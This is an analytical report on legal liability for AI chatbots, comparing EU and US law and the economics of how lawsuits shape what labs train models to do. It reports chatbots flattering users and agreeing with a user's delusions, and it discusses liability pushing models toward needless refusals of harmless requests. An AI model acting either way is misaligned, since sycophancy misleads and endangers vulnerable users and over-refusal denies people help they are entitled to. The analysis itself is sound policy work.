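Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test, except that a court must decide what the public at large is entitled to expect, which may be more or less than ordinary users do expect. The court can hear experts on that question, so a European claimant doesn't face the Californian rule that reserves the consumer expectations test for failures jurors can judge from everyday experience.

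The court has to consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning. Foreseeable misuse counts as foreseeable use, and the recitals give children's behaviour as an example. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability. A claimant doesn't have to propose a safer design, but she can't prove a defect merely by showing that the company later released a better version.

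The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which the recitals describe as damage that affects someone's general state of health and could require treatment. A diagnosed psychosis should qualify, but loneliness or attachment to a chatbot probably wouldn't unless it led to a recognised illness. Financial loss or invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself.

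### Disclosure and presumptions

European courts have traditionally given claimants much less access to a company's files than American discovery does. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents from its existing records, which could help a claimant who would otherwise receive thousands of unexplained test results.

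The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume some of these in certain situations:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
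| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two was too difficult to prove, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one was written partly with AI in mind. The recitals mention machine learning, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works internally to show that proof is too difficult.

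The word "likely" helps claimants most in countries with a demanding standard of proof. A German claimant ordinarily has to convince the judge that a fact is true, while an American plaintiff only has to show that it is more likely than not. If European courts read "likely" as a probability above 50%, German claimants who rely on the last presumption will face roughly the same standard of proof as Californians already do.

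### Responsibility for updates

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11 removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A company keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so ChatGPT would stay within OpenAI's control. A European user harmed by a sycophantic update could argue that the update itself made the product defective.

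It is less clear whether a company is liable for failing to fix an old flaw. The article covers updates "necessary to maintain safety", but the recital on updates is mainly about cybersecurity and adds that the directive creates no duty to supply them. If the chatbot was already defective without the update, the claimant may not need the rule on updates.

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. California's Barker test has no equivalent defence because it allows a design to be judged in hindsight. The defence would be hard to use for sycophancy, which OpenAI described publicly in 2025. It could matter more for a danger that no researcher had thought to test for.

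Chatbots already on sale stay under the old rules unless, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out, a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT has been the same product since 2022 and that each new model is an update. A claimant would answer that the model is the product, or that retraining it was a substantial modification.

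### How far the member states have got

The EU's product liability directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken only preliminary steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

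If a country misses the deadline, someone there can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The courts there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the person might have a claim against the state for its delay.

The national laws are supposed to offer the same level of protection, but they already differ. Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects. The Dutch draft doesn't expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold for showing that proof is too difficult, which Reed Smith thinks may conflict with the directive.

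National law still governs negligence claims. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for them in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member thought the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

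### The same claim in Hamburg and Sacramento

Suppose a 34-year-old accountant with no history of mental illness starts using a chatbot that went on sale in January 2027. For six weeks it agrees with her growing suspicion that her colleagues are poisoning her. She is then treated in hospital for psychosis and loses four months' pay. She sues the developer, arguing that the chatbot's training made it sycophantic.

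| Step | If she lives in Hamburg | If she lives in Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Yes, though the company may call the replies information | Undecided |
| Does her illness count as an injury? | Yes, if medically recognised | Probably |
| Can she get the training records? | Yes, if her claim is plausible and the request is proportionate | Yes, through broader discovery |
| Who has to prove the defect? | She does, unless a presumption applies | Under risk-benefit, the company must justify the design once she links it to her injury |
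| Who has to prove causation? | She does, unless a presumption applies | She does |
| Can the company use the First Amendment or Section 230? | No, though European law also protects free expression | It can try, though Section 230 will probably fail |
| Are punitive damages possible? | No | Yes, with proof of malice, oppression or fraud |

The first difference could decide the case immediately, because if a California judge ruled that the chatbot was a service, the accountant would be left with only a negligence claim.

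If both courts accept that the chatbot is a product, California may be the better place to prove a defect, because the company loses in Sacramento if the evidence on risks and benefits is evenly balanced. In Hamburg, the accountant would lose on the same evidence unless she can use a presumption.

Causation could reverse the advantage. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that a better design would have made the chatbot disagree with her, and a 60% chance that disagreement would have kept her well. The combined chance is 40%, so she would lose in Sacramento. If a Hamburg judge found that the chatbot was defective and that psychosis was typical of that defect, the judge would presume causation. The company would then have to disprove it, and a 60% chance that she would have become ill anyway probably wouldn't convince the judge.

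The accountant may have difficulty showing that the harm is "typical". Under the recitals, courts should rely mainly on similar cases, and the research on chatbots and psychosis consists largely of case reports and patient records without a comparison group. Without better evidence, the judge might refuse the presumption, and the accountant could lose in Hamburg as well.

### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* on 29 September 2025. The bill defines an AI system as software or another tool "capable of making or facilitating predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions" through methods such as machine learning. Every such system would be a "covered product", including both ChatGPT and a bank's credit-scoring program.

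The bill would make a developer liable for negligence if a claimant proved that the developer had not taken reasonable care in the design, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. It would also impose strict liability for a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. That wording is similar to section 402A of the Restatement, and courts have argued for decades about how to measure unreasonable danger. The bill would settle what counts as a product, but it would not end the dispute over the tests for a defect.

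Under the bill, injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier. Families who have already sued would not benefit automatically, though some might try to refile. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, so Californians could probably still use the Barker test. Congress could not remove the First Amendment defence by calling a chatbot a product.

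The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and was still there as of the end of August 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) has barred a company that developed, modified or used AI from defending itself by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

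AB 316 rules out a defense OpenAI might otherwise have raised, that a harmful reply was the independent act of a machine and so a superseding cause that ended the company's responsibility. It also weakens the argument that a model's opacity excuses its developer, at least when the developer uses opacity to shift blame to the model.

Companies keep most of their defences under AB 316. They may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. OpenAI can argue that Adam Raine would have died even without ChatGPT, or that no design decision made a particular reply more likely. The second argument is that there was no defect, and it doesn't depend on the model having acted on its own. AB 316 also doesn't make a chatbot a product, so the accountant in Sacramento would still have to persuade the court that it is one.

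The deaths in the first ChatGPT cases came before AB 316 took effect. California courts presume that new laws don't change the legal consequences of past conduct, but they usually apply new rules of procedure to trials held after the rules take effect. The families could argue that AB 316 only governs what a defendant may argue at trial, while OpenAI could argue that it removes a defence the company had in 2025.

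### SB 243 and other state chatbot laws

SB 243, which also took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots in California. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. OpenAI would have trouble relying on that exemption for ChatGPT, because people also use it for companionship.

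An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It may not offer the chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

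Anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for a court order, lawyers' fees and the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the chatbot is a product or that its design fails either test for a defect. A parent whose child received no crisis referral could base her claim on the missing protocol, though she would still have to connect it to the injury.

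The accountant would get little help from SB 243. She is an adult, she knew she was talking to a machine, and her conversations were about being poisoned by colleagues, not about suicide. The statute does not prohibit a chatbot from agreeing with delusions.

California came close to regulating sycophancy directly. AB 1064 would have restricted companion chatbots for children if the chatbots could foreseeably prioritize validating a child's beliefs over factual accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought it could lead companies to exclude minors altogether.

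New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a response to signs of suicidal thoughts, but only the attorney general can enforce it. Washington and Oregon passed chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027. Washington's HB 2225 prohibits certain manipulative techniques with minors, including excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use. Individuals can sue under the state's consumer-protection act, which compensates only injury to business or property, so a family suing over a death would need a different claim. Oregon's SB 1546 lets injured users sue for either their losses or $1,000 per violation.

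### Federal attempts to override state law

AI companies have asked Congress to replace this growing set of state laws with one national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Under the order, the administration's proposal to Congress would also leave child-safety laws in place.

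In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for another person's unlawful use of their models. If Congress did so in terms that covered private lawsuits, the law could defeat claims like Vandana Joshi's over the Florida State University shooting. It would have less effect on the Raines' complaint, which involves no crime by a user. No general federal law overriding state AI rules is known to have passed by early December 2026.

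Whether a federal AI law would stop design-defect claims could depend on a few words. In Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002), a boat's propeller had killed a woman, and federal law barred states from enforcing a different boat-safety "law or regulation". The Supreme Court allowed her husband's claim because that phrase did not cover judge-made liability. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), a similar ban on state "requirements" for medical devices defeated a patient's design claim. A federal AI law that banned state "requirements" would therefore threaten the families' claims much more than one that banned state "regulations".

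### Whether obeying a safety law protects a company

In most American states, a company that follows a safety statute can still lose a design-defect case. Courts treat such statutes as minimum standards, because a legislature may not have considered the danger that injured the plaintiff. Under Section 4 of the Restatement (Third), compliance is evidence, but not conclusive proof, that a design is safe, while breaking a safety rule makes the product defective with respect to the risks that rule addresses.

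SB 243 leaves little doubt that other legal duties still apply in California, because its own duties are in addition to them. A company that displays a crisis number can tell jurors it did what the legislature asked. The Raines could still argue that the chatbot should have refused to discuss suicide methods, since the statute sets no standard for how reliably a chatbot must refuse.

Compliance with safety standards helps defendants more in some other states. Florida law presumes that a design is not defective if it meets a relevant federal or state safety standard that was meant to prevent the type of harm alleged and was a condition of selling the product. Texas has a similar presumption for mandatory federal standards. Plaintiffs can rebut both presumptions, and the Texas one would not cover compliance with a state law such as SB 243.

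A federal standard can also protect companies completely if Congress or an agency deliberately left them a choice. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), a driver said her car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court rejected her claim because the Department of Transportation wanted manufacturers to choose among several safety systems. A future federal rule that let chatbot companies choose between parental alerts and age restrictions could similarly defeat a lawsuit demanding both.

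The EU directive protects companies less than Florida law does. Obeying the law excuses a manufacturer only if doing so caused the defect, for example because a statute required the feature that injured someone. Otherwise, compliance is one circumstance for the judge to consider, but breaking a relevant safety rule can create a presumption of defect. The accountant in Hamburg might therefore cite the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. She would have to persuade the judge that the ban is a product safety rule and that flattery learned by accident counts as manipulation.

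## How liability exposure could shape what labs train models to do

Lawsuits can change how a company trains its chatbot long before any jury reaches a verdict, because the company wants to avoid being sued again. Economists have studied this reaction since the 1970s, mostly among drivers, factories and manufacturers. There is little direct evidence about language models yet, apart from a two-year record of what chatbot companies changed while families were suing them.

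### Care and activity

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard economic model. A company spends *x* on care, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident that causes harm *h*. The probability falls as spending rises. Society does best when the company minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Without liability, a company that harms strangers pays only *x*, so it spends too little. Suppose a company is deciding how much to spend on making a companion chatbot safer, per million conversations:

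| Spending on safety | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |

The company spends $20,000 on care under either strict liability or negligence, provided courts set the negligence standard at that amount. Under strict liability, it pays for its care and all the harm it causes, so it chooses the spending that minimizes the total. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it took too little care, so it spends just enough to meet the standard and owes nothing for the $50,000 of harm that remains.

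Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of the activity they allow. Suppose these conversations earn $40,000 before safety spending and damages. Under negligence the company makes $20,000 and keeps the feature. Under strict liability it loses $30,000, so it shuts down the feature or finds a less dangerous version. Shavell concludes that negligence permits too much of a risky activity. A ruling that a chatbot is a product could therefore affect whether companies offer companion chatbots to teenagers more than how carefully they train them.

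This conclusion assumes that the company's earnings reflect what the conversations are worth, but many people use chatbots for free. If users also got $50,000 worth of comfort and advice that the company couldn't charge for, the conversations would be worth $90,000, more than the $70,000 they cost society. The company would still stop offering them under strict liability, but not under negligence.

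### Customers, strangers and uncertain standards

Companies need less pressure from courts when customers can see a product's risks, because customers then avoid the product or pay less for it. ChatGPT's users can't observe how often it fails in long conversations, and a teenager in crisis is unlikely to compare failure rates. Third parties such as Suzanne Adams have even less influence because they never chose the product.

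Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that product liability is worth its cost for many widely sold goods, but accept that the case for compensating strangers is stronger. They argue that journalists and regulators watch popular products closely, which is certainly true of ChatGPT. But they make an exception for harms that are rare or hard to trace to the product, and delusions that develop over months of conversation could be both.

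The model also assumes that a company knows how much care courts will demand, which no chatbot company does yet. Shavell shows that moderate uncertainty leads to too much care. Suppose that a company spends $20,000 on care, leaving expected harm of $50,000 and a 50% chance that a court wrongly finds it negligent. Its expected cost is $20,000 plus half of $50,000, or $45,000. If spending $30,000 would cut the expected harm to $45,000 and the chance of a wrong finding to 5%, its expected cost would be only $32,250. The company would spend the extra money, although the total cost to society, care plus expected harm, would rise from $70,000 to $75,000. If courts were so unpredictable that extra care gave little protection, the company might not take it.

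### Refusals and defensive medicine

For a chatbot, extra care often means refusing more requests. Users have no legal claim when it refuses a harmless request, so lawsuits penalise companies for harmful answers but not for needless refusals. Suppose that refusing 100,000 more harmless requests would avoid one lawsuit costing $5 million. The company saves money unless the refusals lose it more than $50 each on average. If each refusal affects a different user who pays $20 a month, more than a fifth of those users would have to cancel for a year before the refusals cost more than the lawsuit.

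Users do object to caution, though. When OpenAI began testing its routing of emotional conversations in September 2025, users reacted strongly enough that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, posted an explanation (reproduced in Willison, 2025). When it announced GPT-4o's retirement four months later, OpenAI (2026) promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, has said that the company lost many of its under-18 users because of earlier protections for teenagers, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

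People who leave a cautious chatbot may move to a more dangerous one. Polinsky and Shavell cite a study of small aircraft in which strict liability raised the accident rate by reducing sales of new planes, so that people kept flying older, less safe ones.

Studies of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose treatments partly to avoid being sued, give some idea of the size of the effect. In 1996 Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared elderly heart patients in states with and without limits on malpractice liability. Direct limits on liability reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber later studied American military hospitals, where active-duty service members couldn't sue for malpractice but their families could. They found suggestive evidence that immunity cut inpatient spending by about 5%, with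 no measurable harm to patients.

However, an unnecessary scan earns a hospital money, while an unnecessary refusal may lose a chatbot company a customer. Doctors who turn away risky patients are a closer comparison. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania specialists, David Studdert and colleagues found that 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up procedures prone to complications or avoiding patients with complex problems. The doctors reported their own behavior during a malpractice insurance crisis, so the figure may be unusually high. The equivalent for a chatbot company would be to stop serving people who mention depression, some of whom have nobody else to talk to.

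Liability can lead doctors to perform either more procedures or fewer. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found in 2008 that limits on damages for pain and suffering increased the use of procedures such as caesareans, which suggests that the threat of being sued had been holding some doctors back. If long, intimate conversations are profitable, liability could similarly restrain a chatbot company from encouraging them, while also leading it to train its models to refuse more.

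### Harms that produce no plaintiff

When a teenager dies after talking to a chatbot, the family has a strong reason to sue and a record of the conversations. Someone who becomes slightly lonelier, or more confident in a false belief, may never notice and would struggle to prove the harm. Liability therefore gives companies more reason to train models not to discuss suicide methods than to train them out of mild flattery, even though the flattery affects far more people.

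The usual standard of proof adds to this problem. Suppose 100 people in some group would develop psychosis each year anyway, and a chatbot causes 40 more cases. If nothing distinguishes the cases, there is a 29% chance that the chatbot caused any given one. None of the 140 people can show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their illness, so the company pays nothing for the 40 cases it caused.

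Shavell describes an alternative called proportional liability, in which the company would pay each of the 140 people 29% of their losses. The total would equal 40 full losses, so the company would have the right incentive. But a court would need to know that the chatbot caused 40 cases rather than 10 or 70, and research on chatbots and psychosis can't yet provide that number.

Companies also address harms that haven't led to lawsuits. OpenAI reversed its sycophantic update in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, and its October retraining covered emotional reliance as well as suicide. Embarrassment and concern for users can also motivate changes.

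### Tests, written rules and warnings

Plaintiffs can use a company's own tests and written rules against it. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture at low speed, and this evidence helped the plaintiff win punitive damages, which the trial judge set at $3.5 million. In Raine v. OpenAI, the plaintiffs likewise rely on OpenAI's written rules and its later tests of longer conversations. A cautious lawyer might advise a chatbot company to test less, or to replace "must not" with "aims to avoid" in its published specification.

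In court filings that became public in November 2025, school districts alleged that Meta had stopped a study after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

Not knowing about a flaw in its model gives a company limited protection, mainly against punitive damages. Skipping an obvious test can itself be negligent, and in California ignorance is no defence to strict liability because Barker allows a design to be judged in hindsight. A company that tests its model and fixes what it finds is therefore usually safer in court than one that doesn't look. A company has most reason to avoid a test when it expects to find a flaw it doesn't want to fix, such as a warm manner that encourages dependence but keeps customers.

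Congress has dealt with a similar conflict in hospitals. Since 2005, federal law has kept out of court certain reports about medical errors that hospitals prepare for recognised safety organisations. The same protection for chatbot tests might encourage companies to look harder for problems. It would also deprive families of some of their best evidence, because they have few other ways to learn how a model behaved before its release.

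According to the commentary on the Restatement (Third), a company should adopt a reasonable safer design if a warning would leave much of the danger in place. Warnings are still tempting because they cost little and leave the model unchanged.

### Evidence from other industries

Polinsky and Shavell collected studies of three industries and found little sign that more liability had made products safer. Small-aircraft makers' spending on product liability claims and their defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate, which had been falling for decades, fell more slowly after liability grew. Lawsuits against makers of a childhood vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. Japan had used a version with fewer side effects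 since 1981, but American regulators didn't license one until 1991.

John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on car deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five safety problems, including the Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that manufacturers had responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation. Lawsuits were not necessary for any of the improvements, though they may have hastened some, partly through bad publicity.

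These findings are a reason to doubt that liability improves safety, but they may not transfer well to chatbots. National accident figures can hide a modest improvement, and aircraft, cars and vaccines were already closely regulated. Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to have more effect where regulation and market pressure are weak. They also note that legal expenses exceed a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim, so even a real improvement in safety might not justify the expense.

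Evidence on innovation is more mixed. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s and estimated that average liability costs raised the share of sales spent on research and development by 15%, while very high costs lowered it. Up to a point, liability can lead to safer designs whose benefits offset its costs. However, the study compared different companies in the same period, so something else about the heavily sued ones could explain part of the result.

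In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied how a sudden rise in suppliers' liability risk affected patenting of medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed, and suppliers began to abandon the whole implant market. Galasso and Luo compared patents for other kinds of implant with patents for non-implant medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, patenting of these implants fell by 36% relative to the non-implant devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which had easier access to other suppliers.

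Congress exempted the suppliers in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the benefit of fewer implant failures.

They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where many small companies depend on a few large suppliers. If a start-up builds a therapy app on OpenAI's model and then goes bankrupt, OpenAI may be the only defendant with money. OpenAI might earn so little from therapy apps that banning them would be the easiest response, even if some helped people.

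*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study by the same economists, Galasso and Luo, found that lawsuits reduced new product launches in the affected categories of medical device, including launches by companies that hadn't been sued. Launches in other categories didn't fall, and patenting didn't slow. By analogy, AI companies might keep researching companion chatbots but release them more slowly.

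### What chatbot companies changed

Character.AI introduced measures to stop minors having sexual conversations with its characters on the day Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, it said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025, after first limiting them to two hours a day. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also dates the restriction to 25 November. The company enforced it with its own age-estimation model and outside tools, and Anand said it would use facial recognition and identity documents if those failed.

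A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI published a 120-day plan, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It promised parental controls within a month and said that sensitive conversations would go to OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI announced the controls on 29 September in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). On 3 October, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 mental health experts had helped, and OpenAI estimated that the work reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%.

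By late January 2026 OpenAI was using software in most of its markets to predict which users were under 18. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, except for some business and education customers, who kept limited access until 3 April. Later that year OpenAI described its safety summaries, which cover self-harm and harm to others, and said it might try similar methods for biology and computer security. In July it began alerting parents when it banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity.

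| Change | Lawsuits shortly before | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's limits on sexual chats, October 2024 | Garcia, the same day | Publicity about her son's death |
| OpenAI's parental controls and crisis training, September–October 2025 | Raine, 26 August | A Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate hearing in September |
| Character.AI's end to open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | Garcia and several later family suits | California's SB 243, signed in October, and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
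| OpenAI's age prediction, by January 2026 | Seven suits on 6 November | SB 243 in force from 1 January |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | The coordinated cases, which blame that model | Falling use |
| OpenAI's alerts about violent activity, July 2026 | Florida's suit, 1 June | The Tumbler Ridge shooting in February |

### How much the lawsuits explain

The timing suggests that lawsuits mattered, but nearly every change followed several kinds of pressure at once. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to lawmakers as well as "a raft of lawsuits". The company credited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, and Anand denied that it was responding to specific safety concerns. Companies being sued have an obvious reason not to say that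 a lawsuit made them change a product.

The companies' specific changes are slightly better evidence that liability influenced them. The Raines had asked the court to order age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm or suicide methods. OpenAI adopted versions of the first two within months, but its announcements did not include the third. SB 243 doesn't ban minors from companion chatbots, so it can't fully explain why Character.AI stopped teenagers from chatting freely. The proposed federal ban or the families' lawsuits may have had more influence.

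OpenAI made other changes too early for the Raine suit to have caused them. On 4 August 2025, three weeks before that case began, it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It said in September that work on its 120-day plan was already under way. Garcia's suit could still have influenced OpenAI, since it showed that a chatbot company could face a wrongful-death claim.

GPT-4o's retirement is weak evidence that liability was decisive. OpenAI had withdrawn the model in August 2025, then restored it because some paying users missed its warmth. The company kept offering GPT-4o for more than five months after the Raines blamed the model for their son's death. When OpenAI retired it, the company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If fear of lawsuits had outweighed everything else, OpenAI would probably have acted sooner.

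Graham's account of the car industry may fit best. Lawsuits can create publicity and attract regulators even if no court finds a defect. The Raines' complaint exposed many of Adam's conversations to journalists and senators within weeks. State officials also copy tactics that work. Bernard and Hendrix note that many claims in the eight state suits of October 2026 resemble those that Meta had recently settled, and suggest that the settlement may have encouraged the states to sue. If lawsuits affect companies mainly through publicity, chatbot suits could influence training even if judges later decide that a chatbot isn't a product, but companies would concentrate on the failures that make the most alarming stories.

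### Insurance and developers that can't pay

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that it could never afford to compensate. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets risks causing a death for which a jury would award $10 million. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of that death by five percentage points prevents $500,000 of expected harm but saves the start-up only $50,000. Shavell notes that a negligence rule can still lead a company to take reasonable care if its assets fall only somewhat short of the harm, because a company that takes such care owes nothing. A company with very few assets may still not take reasonable care.

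Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. Some are rich, but they can't retrain the copies already on other people's computers, and a small app maker can strip out the safety training. One remedy is to hold a wealthier company responsible for what a poorer one does with its model. Shavell favours this where the wealthier party has some control. OpenAI can cut off an app that misuses its model, but an open-weight developer usually can't. Such a rule would therefore push developers to stop releasing their models openly, which would hurt researchers and small businesses.

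Insurance could help small developers pay, but insurers are wary. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A large company without insurance has a strong reason to be careful because it bears its own losses, but a small one may go bankrupt, as Vitek did.

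### Settlements

A company facing many similar cases has an extra reason to settle. Suppose a trial has an even chance of costing OpenAI $10 million, and a loss would also add $1 million to the expected cost of each of 32 other cases. The expected cost of going to trial is then $21 million. OpenAI would gladly pay the family $8 million to settle, and the family might accept, because it could expect to win only $5 million at trial.

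A settlement payment gives the company a reason to avoid similar harm. But if the settlement resembles Garcia's, its terms will be secret and the court will not decide whether the design was defective. Other developers then learn that lawsuits are expensive, but not which design choice to change. They may respond with broad restrictions on teenagers or on conversations about mental health when a narrower fix would have been enough.

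### Proposals for reform

Punitive damages could make companies pay for harm to people who never sue. If only a fraction *q* of those harmed recover anything, Shavell's formula multiplies each award by 1/*q*, so a company that pays one victim in 20 would pay that victim 20 times the harm. American constitutional law makes this difficult. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007) it barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case. Multiplying awards would also magnify courts' mistakes, which would give labs more reason to train models to refuse needlessly.

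In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed imposing punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. This would give companies a reason to prevent disasters that ordinary damages can't deter. However, jurors would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and billions of dollars would depend on their estimate.

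Weil also supports compulsory insurance. Such insurance works well when insurers can see how careful a customer is. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and an insurer could similarly test a chatbot before setting a price. But Shavell warns that if insurers can't observe care, compulsory cover makes companies less careful, because someone else pays for the harm. Insurers have little data on chatbot injuries, and unlike a boiler explosion, a single bad update can affect every user at once. Insurers might require chatbots to refuse requests often as a condition of cover, or decline to insure small developers at any price they could afford.

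Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would create a safe harbour for AI developers. It would shield them from many claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish and update descriptions of how each model works and is meant to behave. This would encourage developers to share information that the risk of lawsuits may lead them to withhold. The bill wouldn't affect the families' cases, which concern ordinary users.

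A similar rule for consumer chatbots would give developers a clear target and reduce their incentive to train models that refuse too much. But publishing a specification doesn't make a model follow it, as OpenAI's April 2025 update showed. If the safe harbour required good test results instead, legislators or regulators would have to choose the tests, and developers would have less reason to look for dangers that the tests left out.
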